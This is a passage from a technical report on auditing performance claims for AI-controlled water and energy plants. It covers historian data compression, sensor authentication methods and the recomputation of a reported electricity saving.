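| 0 | 0.215 | – | Yes | No |
| 1 | 0.205 | 0.010 | No | No |
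| 2 | 0.198 | 0.017 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.197 | 0.018 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.204 | 0.011 | No | No |

An auditor who searches the historian for values below 0.20 finds none, although the sensor produced two.

Some products store extra points around a change, but these may not reveal the breach. AVEVA's *Exception reporting* describes a system that, when a reading leaves the deadband, also sends the reading just before it. If the chlorine rose to 0.240 at minute 5, that system would send 0.204 and 0.240, both above the limit. GE Vernova's *About Collector and Archive Compression* describes software that, when a large jump follows a quiet period, repeats the last reported value one interval before the jump. If the chlorine rose to 0.300 at minute 5, the software would write 0.215 for minute 4, when the sensor had read 0.204.

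The auditor can still identify when a breach could have gone unrecorded. If the last stored value is *s* and the deadband extends *d* on each side, every dropped reading lies between *s* − *d* and *s* + *d*. The auditor can therefore rule out a breach from the historian's data only while *s* − *d* is at or above the limit, which here means a stored value of at least 0.22. When the last stored value was between 0.20 and 0.22, the auditor can't tell whether the plant complied.

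The auditor needs the true deadband for this calculation, but the setting on the screen is easy to misread. GE Vernova's software centres the deadband on the last reported value, so a deadband of 0.02 on each side has to be entered as 0.04. Entering 0.02 would give only 0.01 on each side, and the historian would have stored the 0.198 value. The auditor can check the setting by listing the differences between successive stored values. Apart from special cases, such as a change in data quality, few should be smaller than the deadband on each side.

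A narrower deadband would help, but it would not always be enough. Rockwell Automation's *Historian Point Type parameters* advises setting the deadband slightly below the instrument's precision. For a chlorine sensor precise to 0.01, that might be 0.009. The historian would then store the 0.205 at minute 1, but it would still drop 0.198 and 0.197, which differ from 0.205 by 0.007 and 0.008.

### Historian compression and interpolation

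A historian may apply a second filter that removes readings lying close to a straight line. AVEVA's *Compression deviation* recommends a tolerance of 1 or 2 per cent of the instrument's span for most flows, pressures and levels. The inlet flow meter has a span of 2,000 cubic metres an hour, so its tolerance would be 20 to 40 cubic metres an hour.

One common method is the swinging door. Suppose the last stored flow was 1,000 and the tolerance is 20. The software places hinges at 1,020 and 980 and draws a line, called a door, from each. The doors open just far enough to include every later reading. If the next readings are 1,010, 1,018 and 970, the first two fit, but the doors would have to open past parallel to include 970. The software therefore discards 1,010, stores 1,018, the last reading that fit, and starts again from there.

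When somebody later asks for one value per minute, the historian interpolates linearly between 1,000 and 1,018 and returns 1,009 for the missing minute. This value is close to the true one, but no instrument measured it.

Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004) give a test for such lines in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*. For three successive values *a*, *b* and *c* at equal intervals, the auditor calculates *c* − 2*b* + *a*. The result is zero on a straight line, as it is for 1,000, 1,009 and 1,018. If *n* of these results are zero in a series of *N* values, the compression factor is about *N* ÷ (*N* − *n*). Ten values with six zeros give a factor of 2.5, which means the historian kept four readings out of ten.

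In this test, the auditor has to count values very close to zero as zeros, because rounding can turn a zero into a very small number. A signal that really is constant, such as a setpoint, also gives zeros, even without compression. Exporting at longer intervals than the original readings makes the compression look milder. In one of the paper's examples, the historian kept five of 120 ten-second readings, a factor of 24, but an export at one-minute intervals gave an apparent factor of 4. If the auditor knows the original interval and can count the stored values, it is simpler to divide the expected number of readings by the number stored.

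Thornhill and colleagues also compressed three flow records from BP plants and compared them with the originals. Compression reduced the variance and shifted the mean by a small percentage of the standard deviation, but engineers looking for leaks often rely on small shifts like these. They suggest using data cautiously up to a compression factor of 3 and rejecting anything higher for this kind of analysis. In a set of 21 signals from another company's historian, only five had a factor of 3 or lower, and the highest was 93.8.

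More recent results are similar. In *The Impact of Data Compression in Real-Time and Historical Data Acquisition Systems*, Faqehi, Alhuraib and colleagues (2025) applied swinging-door compression to a simulated signal of 1,000 points and removed between 61 and 92 per cent of them, depending on the tolerance. They report that compression shifted the mean by 2.1 per cent and understated the standard deviation by 8 per cent. Overly aggressive compression missed 35 per cent of brief anomalies. Real signals may behave differently, but a 2.1 per cent error in flow would exceed the one-point tolerance in the earlier savings-claim example.

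Nobody can recover readings that the historian has discarded, but the auditor can ask the plant to switch off both filters for the signals that matter so that the next audit has better data.

### Filled gaps, quality flags and corrections

Software may fill a gap in the data by repeating the last value, drawing a straight line across the gap, copying the same hours from another day, or inserting a model's estimates. A run of identical values from a normally noisy sensor suggests repetition, and values that fall exactly on a straight line reveal interpolation. To find copied hours, the auditor can search for long sequences that match exactly. A good model's estimates are the hardest to spot from the values alone, so the auditor should compare the series with the PLC's message log. If the historian has 60 readings for an hour in which the PLC sent only 49, software supplied the other 11.

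Quality flags, which mark a reading as good or bad, can disappear in an export or understate how long a failure lasted. GE Vernova's software keeps only the first of a run of bad readings, so a three-hour sensor fault may leave a single bad row. An auditor who deletes that row and interpolates would invent three hours of data. The auditor should instead treat the whole period as bad until the next good reading. The auditor should also ask for a count of readings by flag and check that the export has the same totals.

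People also correct historian data, often for good reasons, such as a known calibration error. Some historians keep the old value. According to MathWorks' *Reading Modified Data*, an "extra data" code can show that somebody has changed a value, and a second query then returns the earlier value and the time of the change. The auditor should run that query for the whole period. Finding no changes is only weak evidence that none were made, because the OPC Foundation's standard (*6.6.3 HistoryModifiedData type*) does not require a system to record who made a change or when. So the auditor should also compare the historian with an older backup or a vendor's copy.

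### Clock errors and daylight saving

Each device timestamps its readings using its own clock. A clock that gains two seconds a day will be about twelve minutes fast after a year, so an auditor could match an AI decision to the wrong flow reading.

To measure the clock error, the auditor needs an event that two devices recorded. For example, when a pump starts, its electricity use and the flow rise at almost the same time. The auditor shifts one series against the other until the rises line up best. The size of the shift is the difference between the clocks plus any physical delay. Repeating this for each month shows whether a clock is drifting.

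Grid events may need much finer timing. According to ENTSO-E's slides, 727 megawatts of generation was lost at 12:33:16 and another 928 megawatts at 12:33:17. If the clocks at the sites of the second loss had been two seconds slow, it would have appeared to come first. The panel's report, as quoted by WattClarity, says poor synchronisation made the exact order of many events hard to determine.

Daylight saving can shift time stamps by one hour. Where clocks follow European rules, one day in spring has 23 hours and one in autumn has 25, so a sensor that takes one reading a minute produces 1,380 and 1,500 readings on those days instead of 1,440. The auditor should count readings by day, because these differences cancel out over a year. In central Europe, the times from 02:00 to 02:59 occur twice on the autumn date, and a database that allows one value per time stamp may overwrite 60 readings.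 If only one of two systems changes its clock, the offset needed to align their records will change by 60 minutes on both dates. Exporting everything in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which has no daylight saving, avoids these problems unless the database has already overwritten the readings.

### Testing whether the data are complete

For a sensor that reports every minute, the auditor checks that each hour has 60 readings. This test doesn't work if the system uses a deadband, because missing rows are then normal. Many systems also have a maximum reporting time, after which they send the next reading even if it has hardly changed. If that time is ten minutes, a silence of half an hour suggests that something failed.

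Sequence numbers show more directly whether messages are missing. A device that adds one to a counter with each message might send 4,117, 4,118 and 4,120, which shows that message 4,119 is missing. The auditor has to know when the counter returns to zero. At one message a minute, a counter that runs from 0 to 65,535 does so about every 45 days, and a restart may also reset it. The auditor also has to know which device assigns the numbers, because if the historian numbers messages as they arrive, a message lost on the way leaves no gap. The OPC Foundation standard, for example, allows for a server deleting notifications when its queue overflows. This is most likely when many values change at once, so the losses may fall in the minutes that interest the auditor most.

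Comparing two collection points also helps estimate how many records are missing for events that have no expected count, such as the AI system's commands. Suppose the PLC's log contains 950 commands, the network copy contains 940, and 930 appear in both. Then 20 commands appear only in the PLC's log and 10 only in the network copy. If the two records lose commands independently, the number missing from both is about 20 × 10 ÷ 930, or 0.2, so the combined list of 960 is probably complete. If both records pass through one faulty network switch, their losses are not independent and this estimate will be too low.

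Comparing the PLC's chlorine readings with the historian's would expose the breach at once, so the auditor should compare values as well as row counts.

### Freezing the dataset

Once the auditor has the data, both sides need to be able to show later that nobody has changed them. They can do this with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from every byte of a file. The common SHA-256 method gives a 64-character hash for a file of any size. An unchanged file always gives the same hash, but changing a single reading from 0.198 to 0.208 gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

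The auditor should hash each file as soon as the export finishes, before opening it in a spreadsheet program, which may reformat dates or drop digits when it saves. With many files, it is easier to list every file name and hash in one document and then hash that document. The list should also include the exact query, the time zone, the historian's settings and the declaration of what the data cover. The auditor works on copies and keeps the originals untouched.

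The utility and a third party should each receive the hash on the same day, because anyone who holds both the file and the only copy of its hash can change the file and recalculate the hash. If someone later disputes the data, either side can hash the original file again and compare the result with the recorded hash. A new export can't replace the original file, because a different row order would change the hash even if every reading were the same.

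A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the auditor froze it. It cannot reveal earlier changes, so signatures and witnessed logs have to start closer to the sensor.

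## Establishing whether sensor readings are authentic

To establish that the 14:05 flow reading is authentic, an auditor has to show that it came unaltered from the inlet flow meter at that time. Most plants cannot supply this evidence because their readings don't identify the instrument that produced them. Several techniques can add it, but each protects a reading only after the point in its path where the technique is applied.

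### Why most readings carry no proof of origin

The flow meter reports 1,100 cubic metres an hour by sending 12.8 milliamperes down a pair of wires. A technician's handheld calibrator, which can produce any current from 4 to 20 milliamperes, can send exactly the same signal. Ahmed and Zhou point out that nobody can assure the integrity of such signals without authentication, a check that a message came from the sender it names. A plain current cannot carry the extra data this check needs. Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) report in *NoiSense* that in certain control systems, even cutting the wire between sensor and controller raises no alarm by default.

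The PLC turns the current into a digital message, which could carry proof of its sender. But engineers designed the common industrial protocols, the rules for exchanging these messages, for reliability on closed networks. Modbus, which dates from 1979, has no built-in authentication. Many electrical substations use the IEC 61850 standards, whose fast GOOSE messages report events such as a circuit breaker opening. According to *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks* (2026), any device on the same network segment can fabricate a GOOSE message or replay an old one. *QUIC-TRIP* (2026) reports that IEEE C37.118, the usual protocol for time-synchronised grid measurements, also has few security options.

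Controller manufacturers' own protocols have similar weaknesses. *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 23 PLCs from 13 vendors. All 23 lacked critical data protection, even though some vendors had tried to strengthen their protocols.

Plants also replace this equipment slowly. Kayan, Rana and colleagues (2021), in *Cybersecurity of Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, put its life at over 20 years, compared with 3 to 5 years for office computers. A secured version of Modbus came out only in 2018, and a PLC bought the year before could still be running in 2037. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* (2026) attributes the secured version's limited adoption partly to these long lifetimes.

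### How widely utilities use the secured protocols

Most of these protocols have secured alternatives. DNP3, which many utilities use to communicate with remote sites, has a version with secure authentication. IEC 62351 adds authentication to substation messages. OPC UA, the plant data standard, has security built in, but the plant can switch it off.

Uptake of authentication seems low in operational technology (OT). CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), written with four other US departments and agencies, says that most OT networks run without authentication or encryption. It adds that plants often disable the secure features they have, to simplify integration or keep older equipment working, but it gives no count of either.

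The best numbers are for OPC UA. The security company Bitsight scanned the internet for OPC UA servers from June 2024 to June 2025. Of the 11,206 that listed their security modes, about 80 per cent accepted connections with no security, and 29 per cent offered no other mode (Pinto, *OPC UA Exposure Snapshot*). An earlier scan, *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020), found communication security completely disabled on 26 per cent of 1,114 deployments. The two scans may have counted differently, but their results show no sign of improvement.

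These shares may not apply to utilities in general. Vendors advise against connecting such servers to the internet, so the scans probably found the more careless owners, and Pinto says some of the servers may be decoys set up by researchers. A server that accepts insecure connections may also use secure ones most of the time. Nobody appears to have published a similar count for DNP3 or IEC 62351. An internet scan couldn't produce a count for GOOSE, because its messages travel over the substation's local network without internet addressing.

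CISA interviewed operators about the obstacles to secure communication for a guide it published in February 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, operators said that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component originally did. Most found digital certificates, the files that link a device to its key, hard to manage, and some feared that an expired certificate would make equipment drop a safety message.

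Signing messages is enough for an auditor, because it shows who sent them and whether anyone changed them. Unlike encryption, it also leaves them readable. Many operators assumed that secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. CISA considers signing generally safer for operations too, since an expired certificate doesn't have to stop unencrypted messages.

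In some substations, certain protection messages must arrive within 3 milliseconds, which limits the time available to authenticate them. *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850* (2025) says that suitable authentication codes can still meet sub-millisecond delivery requirements. A water plant that records one flow reading a minute has plenty of time to sign it.

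### Signatures at the instrument or the gateway

A device that signs its readings holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the device. It combines this key with each reading to produce a signature. The auditor holds the matching public key, which lets anyone who has it check signatures but not produce new ones.

The signed message should include the meter's name, the time and a message number along with the value, as in "inlet flow meter; 1,100 cubic metres an hour; 14:05:00 UTC; message 4,117". If a meter signed only "1,100", a dishonest operator could save the signed value and reuse it for any later minute when 1,100 would be convenient. Including the time prevents this, and the message number makes it possible to tell whether any messages are missing. The auditor checks every signature, looks for gaps in the message numbers, and compares the times with another clock.

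The auditor also has to know that the public key belongs to the meter. If the utility supplies the keys after the dispute begins, it could generate a new pair, sign a year of invented readings and hand over the matching public key. The auditor or a third party should therefore record the public key when the meter is installed. The private key should be stored in a chip that prevents it from being copied, or the plant's engineers could use a copy to sign false readings.

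Few existing instruments can sign their readings. For equipment that can't, CISA recommends a gateway, a separate computer that wraps the older protocol in a secure connection. For audit purposes, the gateway would also sign and store each reading. *Secure Data Bridging in Industry 4.0* proposes a related design, in which an OPC UA server collects data from insecure devices and transmits the data securely. One gateway can cover dozens of instruments, so it costs much less than replacing them, but it doesn't protect readings on their way from the instruments to the gateway.

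Substations often use a shared key instead of a public and private key pair. IEC 62351 recommends message authentication codes for GOOSE messages and streamed measurements, according to *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026). The sender calculates a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. This is fast and works well against outsiders, but it is weaker evidence for an auditor, because the receiver could have produced the code itself. If the auditor suspects the control room, a valid code doesn't prove that a reading came from the sensor. The sender could address this by hashing each minute's measurements together and signing the hash with a private key.

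### A valid signature on a false reading

Suppose the true flow at 14:05 is 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and the meter measures it correctly and sends 12.0 milliamperes. Somebody has fitted a device to the wire that adds 0.8 milliamperes, so the PLC receives 12.8 and converts it to 1,100. The gateway reads 1,100 from the PLC, adds the time and message number, and signs the message.

The auditor finds that the signature is valid, the message numbers have no gaps and the clock is right. The gateway has worked as its designers intended, but the reading is still 10 per cent too high. The auditor can confirm that the message came from the gateway, but not that it contains an authentic meter reading.

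Moving the key into a meter with a digital output would stop this particular alteration. The table compares the two positions for changes at different points:

| Where someone changes the reading | If the gateway signs | If the meter signs |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the meter, for example through a wrong calibration setting | Signature valid, reading false | Signature valid, reading false |
| On the wire between meter and PLC | Signature valid, reading false | Signature fails |
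| In the PLC's scale settings | Signature valid, reading false | The PLC's value disagrees with the signed one |
| On the network between PLC and gateway | Signature valid, reading false | Signature fails |
| In the historian | The stored value disagrees with the signed one | The stored value disagrees with the signed one |

The auditor can sometimes find the altered wire without new equipment. Many flow meters have a display that shows the total volume since installation. An auditor who reads it at the start and end of a 30-day month with a steady true flow would find that the total rose by 720,000 cubic metres, while the signed readings add up to 792,000. The display is part of the meter, so altering the wire doesn't affect it. This check would not reveal a wrong setting inside the meter, because that would affect both figures.

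### Logs with an outside witness

A signature does not stop the utility from deleting a whole period of readings and claiming that the gateway was out of order. A hash-chained log makes later deletions and changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash calculated from the new reading and the previous entry's hash:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *r*ₙ),

where *r*ₙ is the new reading and H is a hash method such as SHA-256. Changing one reading changes its hash and every hash after it.

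The chain alone gives little protection against its owner, who could alter a reading from March and rebuild everything after it in seconds. The plant therefore has to send the latest hash to an outside witness, such as the regulator, every hour. The witness needs only this 64-character hash, not the readings. The auditor later recalculates the chain from the plant's records and compares it with the hashes the witness kept. On the evidence scale of 0 to 3, such a log could raise the plant from 1 to 2.

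The operator can still change a reading before the next hash goes out. If the chlorine falls below its limit at 14:05 and the plant sends its hash at 15:00, the operator has 55 minutes to alter the entry. Sending a hash every minute would shorten this to less than a minute. The operator could also keep two chains and show one to the regulator and the other to an insurer, so everyone who receives hashes should compare them. No witness can detect a reading that was false when it entered the log, including the one from the altered wire.

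### Attested hardware

Signatures and logs depend on the software that produces them. If someone replaces the gateway's program with one that adds 10 per cent to every flow reading, its signatures will still be valid. Attestation lets a device show which software it loaded at startup.

When the gateway starts, a security chip receives a hash of each piece of software before it runs. The auditor sends the gateway a random number. The chip signs that number together with the hashes, using a key the manufacturer installed, and the auditor compares the hashes with those of the version the plant was supposed to run. The random number prevents a gateway whose software has been changed from reusing an answer signed before the change.

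The auditor has to check what the hashes cover. If they cover the program but not its settings, a technician could change the meter's scale and the attestation would still pass.

Attackers may also take over a device after it has started. Ma and colleagues found that 14 of their 23 PLCs gave control programs so much freedom that an attacker could load a specially written one and use it to take over the PLC's underlying software remotely. Attestation that covers only the software present at start-up would not detect this. The auditor also needs hashes of the control program, updated each time somebody loads a program.

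### Physically unclonable functions

Anyone who copies a device's stored key can impersonate the device. A physically unclonable function (PUF) avoids storing a key by using tiny differences between chips that arise during manufacture. The auditor sends the chip a number, called a challenge, and the chip's response depends on these differences. The auditor then compares the response with the one recorded for that challenge before installation. A match identifies the chip but doesn't show what is wired to it.

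In *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection*, Oun, Das and colleagues (2026) tried to extend the idea to the readings themselves. They used a simulated water tank, a simulated PUF and a working PLC on a small computer. The simulated PUF compared the electrical distortion of 18 circuits with stored averages and produced an 18-bit response. It accepted only 256 different challenges, so an attacker with access to such a chip could record every response.

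The system made two checks. In a learning phase, it stored pairs of tank levels and PUF responses, and afterwards it accepted a level only if it found the same pair in memory. It ran this check only when the level was within 2 units of a multiple of 20 (from 0 to 300), about a fifth of the range, and otherwise kept its previous result. The second check ran at every level and raised an alarm if the level had changed over the most recent readings by more than the largest change seen during learning.

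In 5.18 hours of normal operation, the system classified 99.97 per cent of 286,281 samples correctly. It also flagged every fault and attack the researchers introduced, including sudden spikes, readings stuck at the top or bottom of the scale, and a hidden circuit in the sensor that subtracted a constant from the level.

These results provide little evidence about the PUF. Oun and colleagues report each detection as a failure of the second check, which only measures how fast readings change and needs no special chip. The output code shows that the PUF check still passed during the spikes and stuck readings. All 72 false alarms came from the PUF check, with 13 to 16 in each of five half-hour periods. At about 15 samples a second, they were probably five episodes of roughly one second each, or about one an hour. At that rate, a plant with 200 sensors would have about 200 such episodes an hour.

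The check's position also limits what it could detect. The PUF read the tank level from the PLC's memory over Modbus, further from the sensor than the wire in the earlier example. A hidden circuit that lowered the reading slowly enough would probably have passed the second check, and the effect of one already active during the learning phase would have been treated as normal behaviour.

### Identifying a sensor by its noise

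Readings from a real sensor fluctuate slightly even when the water is still. Ahmed and colleagues used this noise to identify individual sensors, since small manufacturing differences affect it. Their program divides a series of readings into short blocks, calculates statistics of the noise in each, and assigns each block to the known sensor it most resembles. The auditor doesn't need a cryptographic key, only earlier readings known to have come from the right sensor.

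The test covered 44 sensors: 23 cheap ultrasonic level sensors and 21 instruments of various types in water treatment and distribution testbeds. The program identified sensors with 90 to 97 per cent accuracy, so if it checked all 44 once, it would misidentify between one and four. That is accurate enough to tell an auditor which sensors to inspect, but not to support an accusation of tampering.

The method can detect a replacement sensor or a swap between two sensors. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss a replay attack, in which the attacker records genuine readings and sends them again later, because the recording includes the sensor's noise. It may also miss an attacker who has learned the noise pattern and adds it to invented values. Ahmed and colleagues propose a challenge-response scheme against such attackers.

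A fingerprint based only on the fluctuations around a sensor's average would also miss a constant offset. Adding exactly 100 to every flow reading raises the average but leaves those fluctuations unchanged, so the false data would not change the fingerprint as Ahmed and colleagues expect. The device on the wire in the earlier example might go undetected for the same reason, unless it added noise of its own.

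An auditor would also need readings from the PLC or the instrument, because a historian's deadband discards small changes, which for a steady signal are mostly noise. If the plant has kept only historian data, the auditor can't use this method on past years.

Later work has tried to make fingerprinting usable while a plant is running. The 2017 level-sensor tests used still tanks because moving water adds its own fluctuations. In 2020, Ahmed and Zhou described a way to predict a tank's level from its inflow and outflow and then examine the residual, the difference between the reading and the prediction. They showed how a false offset, which noise alone would not reveal, changed the distribution of residuals. This method needs a good physical model of the tank as well as the sensor's fingerprint. The 2026 PUF experiment also used an electrical fingerprint to learn normal behaviour, but both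 the tank and the chip were simulated, so it adds no evidence about real sensors.

### Proving a calculation on undisclosed readings

A utility may refuse to release its minute-by-minute readings because they could help someone plan an attack. A zero-knowledge proof lets the utility show that it calculated a figure correctly from a fixed set of readings without disclosing them.

Adding up flows is a simple case. Suppose the volumes in three hours were 1,100, 1,080 and 1,120 cubic metres. For each volume *x*, the utility picks a secret random number *r* and publishes

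*C* = *g*ˣ*h*ʳ mod *p*,

where *p* is a very large prime number, "mod *p*" means the remainder after dividing by *p*, and *g* and *h* are public numbers that nobody knows how to convert into each other. *C* commits the utility to the volume but doesn't reveal it, because the random number hides it. When the auditor multiplies the three values of *C*, the exponents add up:

*C*₁*C*₂*C*₃ = *g*³³⁰⁰*h*^(*r*₁+*r*₂+*r*₃) mod *p*.

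The utility then discloses the total of 3,300 and the sum of its random numbers, and the auditor checks that they give the same product. With suitably large numbers, nobody knows a practical way to find a different total that also gives that product. The auditor can therefore confirm the total without seeing any hourly volume. In a complete system, the utility must also prove that no committed volume was negative, because it could use a negative volume to lower the total.

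More general methods can prove that longer calculations, such as the formula for energy saved per cubic metre, were done correctly. The proof can also show that each reading has a valid signature from the meter's key and that all 525,600 readings for the year are present. Producing the proof usually takes much more computing than the calculation itself, but a utility would need only one for an annual report.

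The proof covers only what the agreed formula checks. If someone tampers with the wire so that a reading of 1,000 cubic metres becomes 1,100, the utility can still produce a valid proof of the false figure, 0.273 kWh per cubic metre. Adding the gateway's signatures to the proof would not reveal the tampering, because they are valid too.

An auditor who sees only a proof also loses the chance to notice something unexpected. An auditor with the readings can look for copied days, suspiciously straight lines or a sudden change of scale, but a proof covers these tests only if both sides define them in advance and include them in the calculation. It would therefore be sensible to use such proofs for routine figures and give the auditor a right to inspect the readings if something else looks wrong.

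### Which instruments to secure first

No utility is likely to secure every sensor soon, so the auditor or regulator has to choose a few to secure. The best choice depends on which claims the readings support.

If the flow meter reads 1 per cent too high in the second year only, the calculated saving in electricity per cubic metre rises from 6.4 per cent to about 7.3 per cent. An electricity meter that reads 1 per cent too low that year has the same effect, but the electricity company usually has its own meter for billing, which the plant can't alter. If nobody else measures the water, securing the flow meter should come first. Its readings also determine the coagulant dose, so securing it helps with claims about chemicals as well. The chlorine sensor might come next, because its readings decide whether the plant met a legal limit.

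According to Help Net Security, CISA advises operators to sign messages broadly, starting with remote access and firmware uploads, the updates to a device's built-in software. This order makes sense against outside attackers, but it gives less protection when the operator, who already has legitimate access, may have altered the readings. Signed firmware still helps an auditor who relies on attestation.

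The date meters start signing their readings matters as much as the choice of instrument. If signing starts on the day the AI system goes live, the baseline year is unprotected, and the operator could fake a saving by altering that year's readings. The plant should install the signing equipment at least a year before the AI system starts, or the auditor should limit the finding to the later year.

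A regulator can also require new meters of certain types to sign their readings, and let the old ones be replaced on their normal schedule. If meters last 20 years and plants replace them at an even rate, about a quarter will comply after five years. Fitting gateways now would cover more instruments at lower cost, but the wires between the meters and the gateways would still be exposed to tampering. Early replacement is probably worth the money for the few meters that determine a payment or a legal limit, and gateways can cover the rest.

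If the list of secured instruments is public, a dishonest operator could base its claims on unsecured ones. To prevent this, the regulator could pay for a claimed saving only if the utility calculates it from secured meters.

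## Recomputing reported performance figures

A small hypothetical water utility reports that, in its first year of AI control, its pumps used 12 per cent less electricity than they would have without the AI. The auditor has an agreed definition of the claim and a frozen copy of the raw readings, and must now check whether the saving calculated from those readings is 12 per cent.

### Rebuilding the figure

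The auditor writes a new program from the agreed definition without looking at the utility's code, to avoid copying its mistakes. The program calculates a baseline of 1,000 MWh for the year. The electricity meter shows 910 MWh, so the saving is 90 MWh, or 9 per cent.

The auditor then tries to reproduce the reported 12 per cent by following the utility's own rules for gaps, exclusions and the baseline. If this fails, the utility has either made a mistake or not disclosed all its rules. Here it succeeds once the auditor notices that the utility's data query skips the hours when operators had switched the AI system off. The baseline and the pumps' metered use were both 250 MWh in those hours, so there was no saving. Excluding them leaves a baseline of 750 MWh and metered use of 660 MWh. The saving is still 90 MWh, which is 12 per cent of the smaller baseline.

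To find out what causes the difference, the auditor starts from the utility's rules and changes one at a time. Replacing gap-filled values with raw readings leaves the result at 12 per cent. Restoring the skipped hours lowers it to 9 per cent, so skipping those hours explains the whole difference. If two rules interact, for example because most of the gaps fall in the skipped hours, the auditor should make the changes in both orders and report any part of the difference that depends on the order.

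Even when the percentages match, the auditor should compare the totals behind them. If the baseline and the metered use are both 5 per cent too high, the percentage saving will still be correct.

### Calculating and testing a baseline

Most savings calculations follow the International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP) or Guideline 14 from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. One of the IPMVP's methods, Option C, uses the meter for a whole site. Gondian and Thiery (2026), in *Validation of methods to estimate the uncertainty of buildings energy savings*, set out the calculation. The analyst fits a formula *f* to the site's daily energy use before the change, using conditions *X* such as the outdoor temperature. The formula then predicts what the site would have used on each later day, and the saving is the sum of the differences from the metered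 use *E*:

saving = Σ [*f*(*X*) − *E*].

For buildings, *f* is often a fixed daily amount plus one term that grows on cold days and another that grows on hot days. For pumps, the volume of water matters more. Suppose the small utility's formula is 240 kWh a day plus 0.25 kWh per cubic metre. On a day when it pumps 10,000 cubic metres, the baseline is 2,740 kWh. If the meter shows 2,490 kWh, the saving is 250 kWh.

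Two common measures show how well the formula fits the baseline period. With *n* days, *p* fitted coefficients, predictions *Ê* and average daily use *Ē*, they are:

CV(RMSE) = √[Σ(*E* − *Ê*)² ÷ (*n* − *p*)] ÷ *Ē*

NMBE = Σ(*E* − *Ê*) ÷ [(*n* − *p*)*Ē*]

CV(RMSE) measures the typical daily error. NMBE measures bias, or whether the formula predicts too much or too little overall. RMI (2017), an American energy research group, says the bias over the baseline period should be zero or extremely small.

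Berkeley Lab's *Guidance on M&V 2.0 savings claims* (2019) suggests an acceptance limit of 25 per cent for CV(RMSE). *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) uses stricter limits for an AI system that controls hotel cooling, with a CV(RMSE) of at most 15 per cent and a bias of at most 5 per cent in either direction. Even a 5 per cent bias matters a lot when the claimed saving is small. If the small utility's true baseline could be anywhere from 950 to 1,050 MWh, its saving could be between 4 and 13 per cent.

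A better test is to apply the baseline to days that the analyst did not use to fit it and on which the AI system was not in control. The calculated saving on those days should be close to zero. Ali and colleagues' baseline passed a test of this kind, predicting a hotel's total for 46 such days to within 0.07 per cent. So far their AI controller has logged its advice without acting on it, and they claim no savings.

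They also compared 295 candidate models and ranked them by accuracy, bias and consistency between seasons. An operator could instead pick the model that gives the largest saving, so the agreed specification should include the choice of model.

Baseline models may tend to overpredict energy use, which would look like a saving in an audit. Gondian and Thiery describe earlier research on 537 commercial buildings with no known energy improvements, in which the models tended to predict more energy than the buildings used. The researchers could not tell whether the models were biased or the buildings had become more efficient.

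The boundary can also create a false saving. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) explains that when a trial covers only a few rooms, heat moves between them and adjacent rooms, so neighbouring equipment may do some of the heating or cooling for the trial rooms. Similarly, a pumping station under AI control could use less electricity because a station outside the boundary pumps more.

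### How certain a 9 per cent saving is

The 90 MWh is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the baseline has a standard error of 30 MWh and the meter one of 4.6 MWh (about 0.5 per cent of 910), and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the saving is

√(30² + 4.6²) ≈ 30.4 MWh.

The 95 per cent range extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 31 to 149 MWh. A 12 per cent saving on the full baseline would be 120 MWh, which is well inside this range. The auditor therefore can't say that the true saving was below 12 per cent.

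The exclusion is still a finding. Both percentages come from the same meter and the same baseline, so measurement noise cannot explain the difference between them. The auditor could write:

The plant's readings give a saving of 9 per cent for the full year. The utility reported 12 per cent without disclosing that this figure leaves out the hours when operators had switched the AI system off. The baseline is too uncertain for us to rule out a true saving of 12 per cent.

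The baseline's standard error deserves as much scrutiny as the saving, because it decides what the auditor can rule out. Gondian and Thiery give a simplified version of the approximation in Guideline 14:

σ ÷ *B* ≈ 1.26 × CV(RMSE) × √(1 ÷ *n*) × √[(1 + *ρ*) ÷ (1 − *ρ*)],

where *B* is the total baseline, σ its standard error, *n* the number of days in the reporting period, and *ρ* the correlation between one day's error and the next day's. Errors usually persist for several days, for example during a dry spell, so 365 days hold less information than 365 independent measurements would.

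With a CV(RMSE) of 15 per cent, 365 days and a *ρ* of 0.8, the formula gives 3 per cent, which is the 30 MWh in the example. An auditor who forgot the correlation and set *ρ* to zero would get only 10 MWh. The range for the saving would shrink to 69–111 MWh, and the auditor would wrongly reject the 12 per cent figure.

Even the wider range may be too narrow. In a 2019 test on the 537 buildings, which Gondian and Thiery discuss, the best method's 95 per cent ranges contained the true annual consumption only 71 per cent of the time. Undetected changes in the buildings may explain part of the shortfall. Gondian and Thiery's own method also estimates the uncertainty in the formula's temperature thresholds. It gave reliable ranges in thousands of simulations of French homes, but they did not test it on pumps.

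### A published claim: AI-controlled aeration in France

Few published claims about AI control in the water sector include enough detail to check. The best recent exception is about aeration, in which blowers force air into wastewater so that bacteria can break down the pollution. Veolia, a French water company, uses an AI system from the start-up Purecontrol to run the blowers at many of its plants. Abitbol, Aghion and colleagues (2026), in *Green AI in Industry*, estimated the savings at 164 plants between January 2022 and July 2025.

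They added up readings of each plant's total electrical power, mostly taken at 10-minute intervals, to get its electricity use in kilowatt-hours. For the baseline, they used other plants instead of a weather formula, subtracting the average change at plants where the AI system had not started from the change over the same weeks at a plant where it had. If use fell by 8 per cent at the first plant and by 3 per cent at the others, they would attribute roughly 5 per cent to the AI system. This method assumes that all the plants would otherwise have followed the same trend, and the data from before the AI system started showed no sign that their trends differed.

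The result depends on which question the calculation answers:

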